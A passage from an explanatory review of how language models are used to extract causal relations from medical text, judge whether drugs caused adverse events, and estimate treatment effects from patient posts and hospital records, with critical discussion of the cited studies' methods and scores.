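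Zadrozny contrasts this agreement of about 90% with the much lower agreement between human annotators. But the human annotators worked independently, whereas each model judged a finished answer, which makes agreement easier. The stories were also about events such as landslides and collapsed roofs, where causes are often plainer than in a medical abstract. Still, the low error rate suggests that newer models misread ordinary text much less often than the scores from 2024 imply. He proposes that researchers ask models to explain a text's causal claims instead of marking exact phrases. This would avoid penalising a model for ending a phrase one word early, but researchers would have no simple way to score the answers.

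### From abstracts to graphs

Building a causal graph from a document requires extracting all its causal relations, not just those in one sentence. *Zero-shot Causal Graph Extrapolation from Text via LLMs* (Antonucci, Piqué and Zaffalon, 2023) first tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell cause from effect in single sentences on many subjects. The model got the direction right in 985 of 1,003 sentences known to be causal, and some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the reference labels.

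They then gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 medical abstracts. The model listed the diseases, drugs, treatments and symptoms in each one, merged synonyms, and answered a separate question about every pair. The possible answers were that A causes B, that B causes A, or that neither directly causes the other. An abstract with 20 items needs 190 questions. Experts marked the causal relations in the same abstracts. The model had a recall of about 97% and a precision of about 74% when compared with the experts' graphs.

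The recall is probably too high, because the experts worked from the model's own list of items. If GPT-4 Turbo missed a drug, the experts could not mark any relation involving it, so the omission did not lower the recall.

Antonucci and colleagues suspect that many of the false arrows were indirect effects drawn as direct ones. For example, one abstract describes a biofeedback treatment that helps to stabilise blood sugar by restoring balance in the nervous system. Besides the arrows that pass through the nervous system, a model may add one straight from the treatment to blood sugar. The extra arrow matters little when estimating the treatment's total effect, since the graph already shows that the treatment affects blood sugar. It matters more when estimating the nervous system's effect, because the treatment would then look like a confounder and an analyst might adjust for it unnecessarily.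 Some of the model's graphs also contained loops, which none of the experts' graphs did.

A correct extraction can hide the quality of the evidence. Another of the abstracts reviews a rare, sudden form of type 1 diabetes and lists its "triggering factors", including certain genes, pregnancy, viral infections and vaccination. A model that draws an arrow from each of these to the disease has extracted the claims correctly. But the abstract doesn't include how strong the evidence is for each trigger, so the graph shows the same arrow for one supported by strong studies as for one supported by a few case reports.

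### Rebuilding the diagrams in academic papers

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of reconstructing a paper's causal loop diagram, a drawing of how the parts of a system affect one another, from the text alone. They collected 292 open-access papers that each centre on one such diagram. On average, a paper had about 40,000 characters, and its diagram had 25 variables and 37 arrows.

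The reference graphs were the papers' own diagrams, which 20 economics undergraduates transcribed as lists of arrows. A second person transcribed 37 of the diagrams again, and the two versions matched with an F1 of 98%, so copying errors can't explain low scores. The diagrams record what their authors believed, and matching transcriptions don't show that those beliefs were correct. About 90% of the diagrams contain feedback loops, so they aren't causal graphs in the sense used for the PC algorithm.

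The current version of the benchmark includes models released up to December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1 (53.5%), followed by GPT-5.2 (51.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (50.1%). All three have since been superseded. Of the models' arrows that matched the diagram, only about 1% or fewer were reversed. The models' main problem was leaving things out. Opus 4.5 had a precision of 85% for arrows but a recall of only 31%.

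These scores depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Another language model acted as judge, giving partial credit for near matches and accepting arrows that the text supported even if the diagram lacked them. The headline score also covers both variables and arrows. For Opus 4.5, the alternatives were:

| What the score counts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Variables and arrows, with partial credit | 53.5% |
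| Arrows only, checked against the diagram | 29.7% |
| Arrows only, with the variable names supplied | 55.1% |

In the two rows that score arrows alone, supplying the variable names raised Opus 4.5's score from 30% to 55%, and the other nine models' scores also rose sharply. The scoring methods differ somewhat, but much of the difficulty seems to have been choosing the same variables as the paper's authors. Saklad and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is causal reasoning rather than identifying the variables, because the score is barely higher in the last row, with names supplied, than in the first, but the first row's score isn't for arrows alone.

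The hardest texts were those that left out parts of the diagram. F1 was about half as high for the group of texts that mentioned or implied the smallest share of the diagram's variables as for the group with the largest share. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can't extract a variable that the text omits. Text length made little difference. Between 85% and 90% of the models' arrows had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the diagram, often because the models had found a relation that the text supported but the authors had chosen not to draw.

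An economist drew a graph for one of the papers to show that people can do the task. She or he found the three main causes but connected them to household income, whereas the diagram connected them to grain output. The researchers accepted this as a valid broader version. Without human scores on many papers, it is hard to know how far 53.5% is below human performance.

Biomedical texts were not clearly easier or harder for the models than other texts. The researchers grouped the papers by similarity, and the models' average F1 was 40% on the 54 papers in the group centred on the health professions, compared with 37% to 41% on the other groups. These differences could be due to chance. Causal loop diagrams come from a field that models whole systems, so this result may not apply to papers about how a drug works.

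### What a clinical note can show

Notes are harder to read than papers because they contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. Arsenyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues (2023) used records from an eye clinic in California in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Construction*. They asked 12 models questions about age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, such as what causes it, and instructed them to answer only from the notes. The researchers combined the answers from 320 notes into separate lists of treatments, risk factors and accompanying features. Annotators, including a retina specialist, compiled the reference lists from the same notes.

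The best model, Google's FLAN-UL2, had a precision of 84% and a recall of 88% on risk factors. Llama 2 had a recall of 75% but a precision of 38%. Four of the seven models built like today's chatbots gave answers too disorganised to score. The reference list seems to have had only eight risk factors, so finding one more or one fewer would change recall by about 12 percentage points.

That list also mixes causes, such as smoking and genetics, with consequences of the disease, such as scarring and fluid under the retina. Arsenyan and colleagues suggest that such graphs could help researchers identify confounders when they design trials. But scarring mediates some of the harm that smoking does to vision, so an analyst who adjusted for it as a confounder would underestimate that harm.

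Some of the paper's examples contain similar mistakes. One note advises a patient to watch for distorted vision, and a model gave "metamorphopsias or visual changes" as the cause of the disease. The researchers list this answer as correct, although distorted vision is a symptom. Another note states that a related disease has no specific treatment but certain vitamins "MAY help". The model's answer, which the researchers also list as correct, names the vitamins but leaves out the "MAY".

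A third note records that a patient's macular degeneration is mild and "not the cause of his blurred vision". A model that missed the "not" would extract a relation that is true of many patients but, in the doctor's judgement, false of this one. A graph that combines hundreds of notes can't preserve that distinction, even though the man's treatment could depend on it.

These notes contain several kinds of claim. The statement that smoking is a major risk factor is general knowledge that the clinic passes on to patients, so its presence in a record doesn't show whether smoking harmed that person. The remark about blurred vision is a clinician's judgement after examining a patient. It may well be right, but the note doesn't show what the man's sight would have been like without the disease. Doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions likewise don't show what would have happened without the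 drug.

Finding the same relation repeatedly in clinical notes adds little evidence for it. Arsenyan and colleagues kept a relation only if it came up at least ten times, which helps to remove a model's stray errors. But ten notes from one clinic may repeat the same advice. Although the researchers removed near-identical notes, a standard sentence could remain in notes that otherwise differed.

Notes can still provide causal information that is missing from a spreadsheet. In *MIMICause*, Khetan, Rizvi and colleagues (2021) propose combining the causal accounts in clinical notes with structured data on diagnoses and medications. A note may record when symptoms began, how ill the patient looked and why the doctor chose a treatment. The doctor's belief is good evidence of why the treatment was chosen, because it led to the decision. A note such as "started treatment because she was deteriorating"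 strongly supports an arrow from severity to treatment, which an analyst needs in order to adjust for confounding by indication. A later note by the same doctor, "improved on treatment", is much weaker evidence for an arrow from treatment to recovery, since the patient might have improved anyway.

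## Judging whether a drug caused harm: HIV treatment and adverse event reports

A clinical note may record that a patient's muscles began to ache after she started a new drug. Whether the drug caused the aching is a counterfactual question, so even a perfect randomised trial may only narrow down the answer. Suppose such a trial finds muscle damage in 15 of every 1,000 people who take the drug and in 10 of every 1,000 who don't. At most 10 of the 15 would have had the damage anyway, so the drug must have harmed at least five. But it could have harmed all 15 if it also protected 10 other people. If a doctor knows only that a patient took the drug and has muscle damage, the chance that the drug caused it is between about 33% and 100%.

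Nobody can observe whether a drug caused harm, so researchers compare a model's judgement with other judgements. In a study of HIV treatment, those other judgements also came from models.

### Sixty cases about HIV drugs

People with HIV usually take a combination of drugs for life, and many also take medicines for other conditions, so their doctors must watch for interactions. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write 30 short cases each about such interactions. The 60 cases included 20 questions each about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Each question came with a yes/no answer and an explanation. Seven models, including the two that wrote the cases, then answered every question five times from a short prompt.

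The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 reports and each blames the drug in 90 of them. If their judgements were unrelated, both would still blame the drug in about 81 reports and neither would blame it in one, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 90 reports, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

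When Llama 3.3 received each question separately, its five sets of answers agreed with one another at 0.96 but with the written answers at only 0.15. On the intervention questions, it answered "yes" in 80% of cases whether the written answer was "yes" or "no", so its answers there, though very stable, had no relation to the written ones. When the questions came in groups of 30 in a single chat, its agreement with the written answers rose to 0.41, the highest in the study. Llama 3.3 had written half of the cases, so some of its answers probably contradicted ones it had given earlier.

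A model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly consistent but often wrong, so consistency doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. Inconsistency is more informative, because a model that gives both answers to the same yes/no question must be wrong at least once. Disagreement with the written answers doesn't show that a model was wrong, since those answers came from models and may be mistaken. Prosperi and colleagues accept this and present their results as evidence about consistency only.

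To test whether extra information would change the answers, the researchers also attached one of six documents on HIV treatment or drug interactions to the prompt. GPT-4o's agreement with itself fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and Llama 3.3's from 0.96 to 0.78. Neither model moved closer to the written answers. The new prompt also asked for a brief explanation, so the document may not be the only reason for the fall. A changed answer could be a correction or a new error, and nobody can tell which without reliable reference answers.

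The prompt for writing the cases linked to online treatment guidelines, which neither model could open. Llama 3.3 still cited a guideline page in every explanation, while GPT-4o cited none. Both models said they had no internet access only when the researchers asked them directly. A working link in a model's explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model consulted the page.

### What the experts thought

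Six specialists, three physicians and three with doctorates in pharmacy, rated each case together with its answer and explanation. On their scale, 1 meant nonsensical or wrong, 3 meant naive or only partly accurate, and 5 meant highly sound. The average rating was 3.42 and varied little between associations (3.55), interventions (3.34) and counterfactuals (3.37).

The experts' agreement with one another varied more. The researchers measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how similarly the raters ranked the cases. W was 0.54 for associations, 0.46 for interventions and 0.33 for counterfactuals. The counterfactual score is low, since six people rating at random would score about 0.17 on average. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between the rankings of two typical experts. The confidence intervals for associations and counterfactuals overlap, so the true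 decline may be smaller. The models' agreement with the written answers was also highest for associations and lowest for counterfactuals.

A middling rating is hard to interpret because a single number covered both the realism of the case and the quality of the reasoning. The experts complained about outdated drugs and combinations that no doctor would prescribe, which are faults in the case, not in the causal answer. But some answers were wrong. One claimed that the HIV drug dolutegravir raises levels of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and an expert pointed out that treatment guidelines list no such interaction.

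### Two questions about atorvastatin

Two of the 60 cases concern a 30-year-old with HIV and a history of muscle disease who takes bictegravir, an HIV drug. The question in the first is whether starting atorvastatin, another cholesterol drug, would increase the risk of muscle damage. The written answer is "no", on the grounds that atorvastatin and bictegravir don't interact, but atorvastatin occasionally damages muscle on its own. With the short prompt, 47 of the models' 50 answers were "yes". These were almost certainly right, but the study counts all 47 as disagreements.

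In the second case, the patient has already developed muscle damage after starting atorvastatin. The question is whether the patient would have avoided it without atorvastatin or with a different cholesterol drug. The written answer is again "no", while the models answered "yes" 43 times and "uncertain" seven times. Here both "no" and "yes" are too confident, and "uncertain" is the most defensible answer. The old muscle disease might have flared up anyway, and the different drug might have been another statin with the same side effect. The case also doesn't give the type of muscle disease, the dose, or whether the symptoms eased when the patient stopped taking the drug.

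All but one of the experts rated the written answer of "no" highly, although their comments included objections that the question was vague and that atorvastatin raises the risk by itself. A high rating therefore did not guarantee that the answer was right.

Prosperi and colleagues think their prompt probably caused the problem, because it told GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to write about drug interactions. The same mistake recurred in other cases, so errors in the written answers must account for part of their low agreement with the models. The yes/no format also lowered agreement. In one case, a patient taking dolutegravir and the tuberculosis drug rifampin developed liver damage, and the written answer blamed rifampin. One model replied that liver damage has many possible causes and that it would need to know more about the patient. A careful doctor might say the same, but this reply could not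 match the written "yes".

### Scoring a suspected reaction

Drug-safety experts face the same question about far more cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected reactions in its FAERS database, which received more than two million in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011. Each report shows that someone suspected a drug, and an assessor may then have to judge how likely the drug is to have caused the reaction.

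A common method is the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions. An unknown answer scores 0. The last column applies the scale to an invented patient whose kidneys failed after she took ibuprofen:

| Question | Yes | No | Ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have conclusive reports linked the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 2. Did the reaction start after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
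| 3. Did it improve when the drug was stopped? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the drug was restarted? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, dehydration: −1 |
| 6. Did it occur with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Not tested: 0 |
| 8. Did its severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
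| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, blood test: +1 |

Her total is 4, which makes ibuprofen a "possible" cause. That category covers scores of 1 to 4, while 0 or less is "doubtful", 5 to 8 is "probable" and 9 or more is "definite". If the assessor had ruled out dehydration and every other explanation, question 5 would have scored +2 instead of −1, raising the total to 7 and the rating to "probable". That question is also among the hardest to answer. *Application and evaluation of the global trigger tool approach*, a study of older hospital patients, notes that assessors struggle to exclude other causes in people who take many drugs, and that the scale can't be used to assess interactions between drugs.

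The other common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). An assessor weighs similar evidence without assigning points and chooses "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely" or one of two further categories for reports that lack information. "Certain" requires the reaction to have returned when the patient took the drug again (a positive rechallenge).

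Both methods standardize how evidence is turned into a category, but neither shows what would have happened without the drug, and experts who use them often disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, seven investigators applied the Naranjo scale to the same 40 cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.45. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study in which five senior experts judged 31 suspected reactions and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05).

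Like Llama 3.3, experts can be more consistent with themselves than with others. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team reviewed the same 25 patients' records twice, a year apart, to judge whether a drug had caused harm. Agreement between the team's first and second judgements was 0.74, compared with 0.24 between different raters.

### InferBERT and the word "do"

In an early attempt to automate this work, *InferBERT*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model called ALBERT to predict outcomes from reports rather than answer questions. They rewrote FAERS reports as standard sentences about the patient, drug, dose and reaction. The model had to predict which patients had acute liver failure in 36,661 reports on painkillers and liver problems, and which patients had died in 27,245 reports on the opioid tramadol.

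It was right 78% of the time on liver failure, compared with 59% for always answering "no", and 95% of the time on deaths, compared with 63%. The task on deaths was easier than it looks because one of the recorded reactions was "completed suicide", which means the patient died.

The researchers then looked for causes with a step they called do-calculus, after Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions. For each term, such as a drug or an age group, they compared the average predicted risk in reports that contained it with the average in reports that didn't. This comparison measures only an association, since it uses no causal graph and doesn't adjust for confounders. If the predictions are accurate on average, it gives roughly the same answer as counting how often the outcome occurs with and without the term.

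Wang and colleagues' analysis correctly identified acetaminophen (paracetamol) as a cause of acute liver failure, which is already well known. It also identified death as a cause, because patients whose reports recorded a death had a higher predicted risk of liver failure (0.68 against 0.30), but it is liver failure that causes death. Wang and colleagues describe the causes they found as highly consistent with clinical knowledge, which is true of most of them if they are read as associations rather than causes.

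FAERS contains only people with a suspected reaction, so nobody can use it alone to calculate how often a drug's users come to harm. For liver failure, the researchers also selected reports that mentioned a liver problem, which can create false associations through collider bias.

### Models beside expert assessors

More recent studies have given chatbot-style models the reports and the assessment rules. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5 followed a WHO procedure correctly in only 34% of 150 vaccine reports. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, then tested three small models trained on medical text. The best model put 63.3% of 150 reports in the same Naranjo category as two experts did.

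A model could match the experts' category without sound reasoning. TinyLlama, the smallest model, matched it on 56.7% of reports, even though 30% to 60% of its responses to each Naranjo question contained errors such as straying from the instructions. Most reports were "possible", so a model could often be right just by giving that answer. The experts agreed with each other on every question in all 150 reports, far more than assessors did in the studies of human assessors, which suggests that they shared detailed rules or did not work independently.

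Three larger studies tested newer models on FAERS reports. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with the Naranjo scale. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, compared four models from OpenAI and Google using the WHO-UMC categories. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided the Naranjo scale among four AI agents, each with its own task. The table compares their agreement with the score for always choosing the experts' commonest category:

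| Study | Model | What it assessed | Same category as the experts | Always the commonest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100 reports | 45% | 65% |
| Ha and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 337 drug–reaction pairs | 69% | 61% |
| Ha and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 337 drug–reaction pairs | 80% | 61% |
| Lopez and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a human scorer | 1,562 drug–reaction pairs | 79% | 56% |

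GPT-5.2 did worse than a program that called every drug a "possible" cause. Across all 723 reports in the study, its total scores had almost no correlation with the assessors' (0.08). Much of the disagreement was over a scoring convention for question 2, which is about timing. The assessors gave 0 in 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing, while GPT-5.2 often gave +2 because it inferred from the context that the drug came first. That inference may well be right, since people seldom blame a drug for a reaction that started before they took it, but giving +2 without the dates broke the assessors' rule.

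Heckmann and colleagues raised agreement with the assessors from 45% to 72% by changing GPT-5.2's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. No temperature worked better than another on average. The gain came from searching for settings that suited individual reports, using a measure that included agreement with the assessors' answers. Someone assessing a new report would not have those answers, so the 72% does not show how well the method would work in practice. It is also only seven points better than always answering "possible".

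Some of the 79% agreement for the four agents is between two sets of scores from the same person. The agents wrote summaries and reasons but did not assign most of the points. A junior assessor scored their output and had also done the first round of scoring for the reference answers, which a senior expert then reviewed. In addition, 371 of the 1,562 pairs came from a single report.

Percentage agreement should be reported with kappa because it can be high simply when most scores are the same. On question 2, agreement was 96.8% but kappa was 0.49, because nearly every score was 0. On five other questions every score was 0, so agreement was 100% and kappa could not be calculated. On question 5, about other causes, agreement was 85.4% and kappa was 0.27. Kappa was 0.92 on question 10, but the agent only had to decide from the reaction's name whether a doctor could observe it. The agent did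 not look for test results that confirmed the reaction in that patient.

Ha and colleagues ran the most convincing of the three studies. Three experts assessed each pair independently, after practice rounds to agree on how to interpret the categories, and their assessments had a kappa of 0.76. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.64 with their majority verdict. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this agreement, because FAERS reports don't include causality assessments. However, the researchers chose reports with complete treatment dates, which many reports lack, so the result may not hold for typical reports.

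Gemini did well on "unlikely" and "probable", with F1 scores of 90% and 79%, but reached only 29% on "possible". It labelled 72% of the pairs that the experts considered "possible" as "unlikely" or "probable". Ha and colleagues propose that a model sort the reports and experts carefully review those it labels "possible", but most of the borderline cases would then miss that review.

The paper also compares the models' agreement with themselves over five runs (0.73 to 0.92) with the agreement between experts (0.76) and concludes that models and experts are similarly variable. But the models' figure measures self-consistency, so it should be compared with how consistently the same expert judges the same case again. Even if models and experts were equally consistent on that measure, it would not show that either was right.

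### Picking the most likely drug

A simpler task is to choose which of a patient's drugs is the main suspect. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 45 reports, counting a choice as a match if the experts had also named that drug. ChatGPT 5.2 in its instant mode and Gemini 3 Pro each matched in 91% of reports, pharmacy students in 87%, and the main suspect named in the original report in 78%. The students typically took about ten minutes per report, and the models about half a minute or less.

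Experts had named more than one main suspect in 28 of the 45 reports, which made a match easier. The researchers also treated five runs on each report as separate evidence, so the models' lead over the original reports is less certain than the published p-value of 0.037 implies. The 50 reports they started from appear to make up most of the sample in Ha and colleagues' study, so the two results are not independent. Still, a fast second opinion from a model could be useful when the original report names an implausible drug. Jung and colleagues cite reports that named pegfilgrastim as the suspected cause of a fever with a low white-cell count during chemotherapy, although doctors give the drug to prevent this complication.

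Ranking the drugs doesn't establish that any of them caused the reaction, and all of these studies measure agreement with people who can't observe the answer either. Rechallenge can provide more direct evidence. If a rash disappears when a patient stops a drug and returns when she restarts it, the second episode is a small experiment on that patient. Ha and colleagues found 6,228 reports with a positive rechallenge among the nearly 1.5 million from 2024. They used a few as examples of "certain", but the models could read the rechallenge result in the report. A harder test would hide that result, mix in reports where the reaction did not return, and ask the model to predict whether it returned in each case. The patients would not be typical, since doctors rarely restart a drug after a life-threatening reaction, but the reference answer would be what happened to the patient rather than another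 assessor's opinion.

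## Estimating treatment effects from patient text and hospital records

A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know how much better patients do on one than on the other. Several research groups have tried using language models to help estimate such effects, usually without asking the model for the estimate itself. The model extracts treatments, outcomes and confounders from text, draws the causal graph, or writes the program, and a statistical formula then computes the effect. In 2023, Naik and colleagues estimated treatment effects from a lung cancer graph drawn by GPT-4. In *TRIALSCOPE* (2023), language models turned scanned clinical reports into structured patient histories, and a separate causal model used the histories to simulate a trial. The language model doesn't do the arithmetic in this approach, but the formula can't detect a misread outcome or a confounder that nobody recorded.

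### Drug comparisons from Reddit posts

People with diabetes or migraine often describe online which drug they took and what happened. *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit posts to estimate four differences in effect between drugs that randomised trials had already measured.

For the diabetes drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, the researchers began with 577,733 posts and comments, which they cut to 50,654 using simple rules and keyword searches. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out 21,229 relevant ones, of which 4,619 named one of the two drugs and gave enough information to work out whether the writer had lost at least 5% of their weight. Removing posts by people who clearly didn't meet the trial's entry rules, such as those without type 2 diabetes, left 1,265. Many of these posts lacked details the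 analysis needed, such as age, weight and blood sugar level, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to guess them. They then used Llama 2 to estimate, from each post, probabilities for which drug the writer had taken and whether they had lost the weight.

The main estimator is a version of inverse propensity weighting, which divides each patient's outcome by the chance that a similar patient would get the same treatment. Among the 1,000 patients in the first section's example, doctors treated 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. The 160 deaths among treated severely ill patients count as 160/0.8 = 200, and the 10 among treated mildly ill patients as 10/0.2 = 50, for a total of 250 deaths per 1,000. Among untreated patients, the 50 deaths in the severely ill and 80 in the mildly ill give a total of 50/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 350. Weighting therefore gives the correct 10-point reduction in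 mortality, whereas the unweighted comparison gave a misleading 8-point increase.

Dhawan and colleagues replace each patient's known treatment and outcome with the model's probabilities:

(1/n) ∑_i ∑_{t,y} P(t, y | post i, x_i) × [t·y / e(x_i) − (1 − t)·y / (1 − e(x_i))]

Here t is 1 for the first drug and 0 for the second, y is 1 if the outcome occurred, x_i is the writer's characteristics, and e(x_i) is the share of people with those characteristics who took the first drug. If a post's writer had a 90% chance of having taken the first drug and lost the weight, the post counts as nine tenths of a patient who did both.

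The estimate is correct only if four assumptions hold. As in any observational study, the characteristics must include every confounder, and every kind of patient must have some chance of taking either drug. The posts must also be a random sample from the right population, and the model's probabilities must match the true probabilities given each post. This last assumption is harder to meet when posts are vague. Dhawan and colleagues point out that if every post were blank, the model would have to simulate the trial's outcomes without any data.

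The estimates were close to the trial results. All figures are percentage points, for the first drug minus the second:

| Drugs | Outcome | Trial | Posts, unadjusted | Posts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirzepatide, semaglutide | Lost at least 5% of weight | +10.1 | −33.6 | +9.1 |
| Liraglutide, semaglutide | Lost at least 10% of weight | −14.7 | −83.6 | −12.5 |
| Topiramate, erenumab | Stopped because of side effects | +28.3 | +29.1 | +25.6 |
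| Topiramate, botulinum toxin | Stopped because of side effects | +41.0 | +21.6 | +42.5 |

The researchers chose their prompts, filters and categories using the tirzepatide comparison, where they could see the trial result, and kept those choices for the other three. The estimator in the table had also done best on that comparison and on two synthetic datasets, so they did not select it to suit the remaining trials. Other versions of the method were off by up to 7.6 points. An error below 3 points is about the best anyone could expect, because the trial results are uncertain too. The tirzepatide trial had about 470 people in each of these two groups, so its result has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

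### What the models may have known

All four trials were in print by 2022, and Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo came out in 2023, so both models may have been trained on the results. They weren't asked to recall a trial, but this training could still have influenced the estimates. If a migraine patient's post is unclear about why she stopped taking topiramate, a model trained on reports of how often trial participants stopped because of side effects may infer that she stopped for the same reason. The filters reduced this risk by keeping only posts with information about the outcome.

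The estimates improved as the researchers added posts, which recall of trial results alone would not explain. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo's guesses about missing details with random ones made the tirzepatide estimate worse, so the model's background knowledge helped, but knowing what diabetes patients are typically like is different from knowing a trial's result. Swapping the drug names in the posts would test for recall more directly, because the estimate should then change sign only if it came from the posts. Chou and colleagues ran a similar check when they disguised the job-training experiment and shifted its effect.

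Some of the agreement between the estimates and the trials is hard to explain, regardless of what the models already knew. The tirzepatide trial measured weight after 40 weeks, but the drug reached American pharmacies only in mid-2022 and the posts end that December, so hardly any of the writers could have taken it for more than about 30 weeks. For liraglutide, adjusting for six characteristics, each with only two categories, moved the estimate by 71 points. Confounding is seldom that strong, so the unadjusted figure may reflect something else, such as how many people wrote about each drug. For erenumab, the unadjusted estimate was closer to the trial result than the adjusted one.

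Dhawan and colleagues' own calculations suggest that the tirzepatide estimate is not robust to large amounts of unmeasured confounding, although they say it is. Suppose tirzepatide users would have been 15% more likely than similar semaglutide users to lose the weight whichever drug they took, for example with a 69% chance instead of 60%. The estimate would then fall from about +9 to −1.4. The first people to seek out a new drug could easily be motivated enough to create a difference that large.

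Who chooses to write a post can also bias the estimate. When the researchers selected customers from a marketing dataset in a way that depended on where they lived and how they shopped, the estimated effect was −3.5 points, while the true effect was +6.1. In the drug comparisons, they reduced this problem by pairing drugs that people seemed equally likely to write about. They recommend using the method to decide which trials to run first, since an estimate takes days and costs at most a few hundred dollars. They advise against using it to recommend treatments.

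### When a patient's description leaves things out

A hospital could train an estimator on complete medical records, which lack the gaps in Reddit posts, but the people who later use it may only be able to describe how they feel. A woman typing into a medical chatbot may report that she is dizzy without knowing her blood pressure or kidney function. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this mismatch between the training data and what users report can bias the estimated effect, and proposes a correction.

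Suppose all 1,000 patients in the first section's example would describe themselves as "very tired", however ill they were. The death rate was 34% among treated patients and 26% among untreated patients, so an estimator that learned to predict death from the description and the treatment would estimate that treatment raises the risk by 8 points. The correct estimate is the average effect among everyone who would write those words, which is a 10-point reduction. The death rate would have been 25% if everyone had received treatment and 35% if nobody had. Ma and colleagues' formula therefore gives a bias of (34 − 25) − (26 − 35) = 18 points, which is the gap between +8 and −10.

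Their correction estimates effects from the full records first and brings in the text afterwards:

effect given the text = average of (effect given the full record) among patients who would write that text

It has three stages. In the first, the researchers calculate a value for every patient in the training data:

μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + A·(Y − μ₁(x)) / π(x) − (1 − A)·(Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − π(x))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment for a patient with record x, π is the chance of treatment, A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y is the actual outcome. The last two terms correct the predictions using actual outcomes, so with enough data the average effect is right if either the predicted outcomes or the treatment probabilities are right. In the second stage, a language model writes the description that each patient might have given, because the training records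 contain none. In the third, a regression learns to predict the first-stage value from the description. A new patient then needs to supply only a description.

The researchers tested this on records from 19,435 patients in a stroke trial and 38,597 in intensive care. They simulated part of the data so that they knew the true effects. On the stroke data, the typical error in the estimated effects was 0.116, about 40% lower than the 0.192 for the best of four methods that used only the text. On the intensive care data, it was 0.179 compared with 0.274, a reduction of about 35%. When the older GPT-3 wrote the descriptions, the errors rose to 0.141 and 0.205, but they were still lower than those of the other methods.

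The test was easier than real use because a language model wrote the descriptions for both training and testing. Real patients may write one line, leave out an embarrassing symptom or mention something that no record contains. Chatbot users may also be less ill than hospital patients, which would change the average effect of a treatment even if its effect on each kind of patient stayed the same. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate by 30 percentage points among the severely ill but raises it by 10 points among the mildly ill. If hospital patients who call themselves "very tired" are split evenly between the two groups, the treatment lowers their death rate by 10 points on average. If nine in ten chatbot users who write those words are mildly ill, it raises theirs by 6 points. Even with the correct average, a chatbot would give both kinds of patient the same advice. A chatbot that could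 ask a question or order a test to find out how ill the patient is would do better than one that only corrected the average.

### A graph for each hospital patient

In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, published in August 2026, Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues used a language model to draw causal graphs rather than to read outcomes. They wanted to know which of 11 proposed changes at a San Francisco hospital, such as faster scans or earlier discharge planning, would shorten patients' stays most. None of the changes had been made yet, so there were no patients under the new policies to compare with other patients.

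Each graph shows one patient's stay as a series of events, from admission to discharge, with arrows from each event to those that had to wait for it:

time of an event = time of the latest event it waits for + its own waiting time

Suppose a patient can leave after both a heart scan at hour 72 and a meeting with a social worker at hour 60. Moving the scan to hour 24 would shorten her stay by only 12 hours, because she would still have to wait for the social worker.

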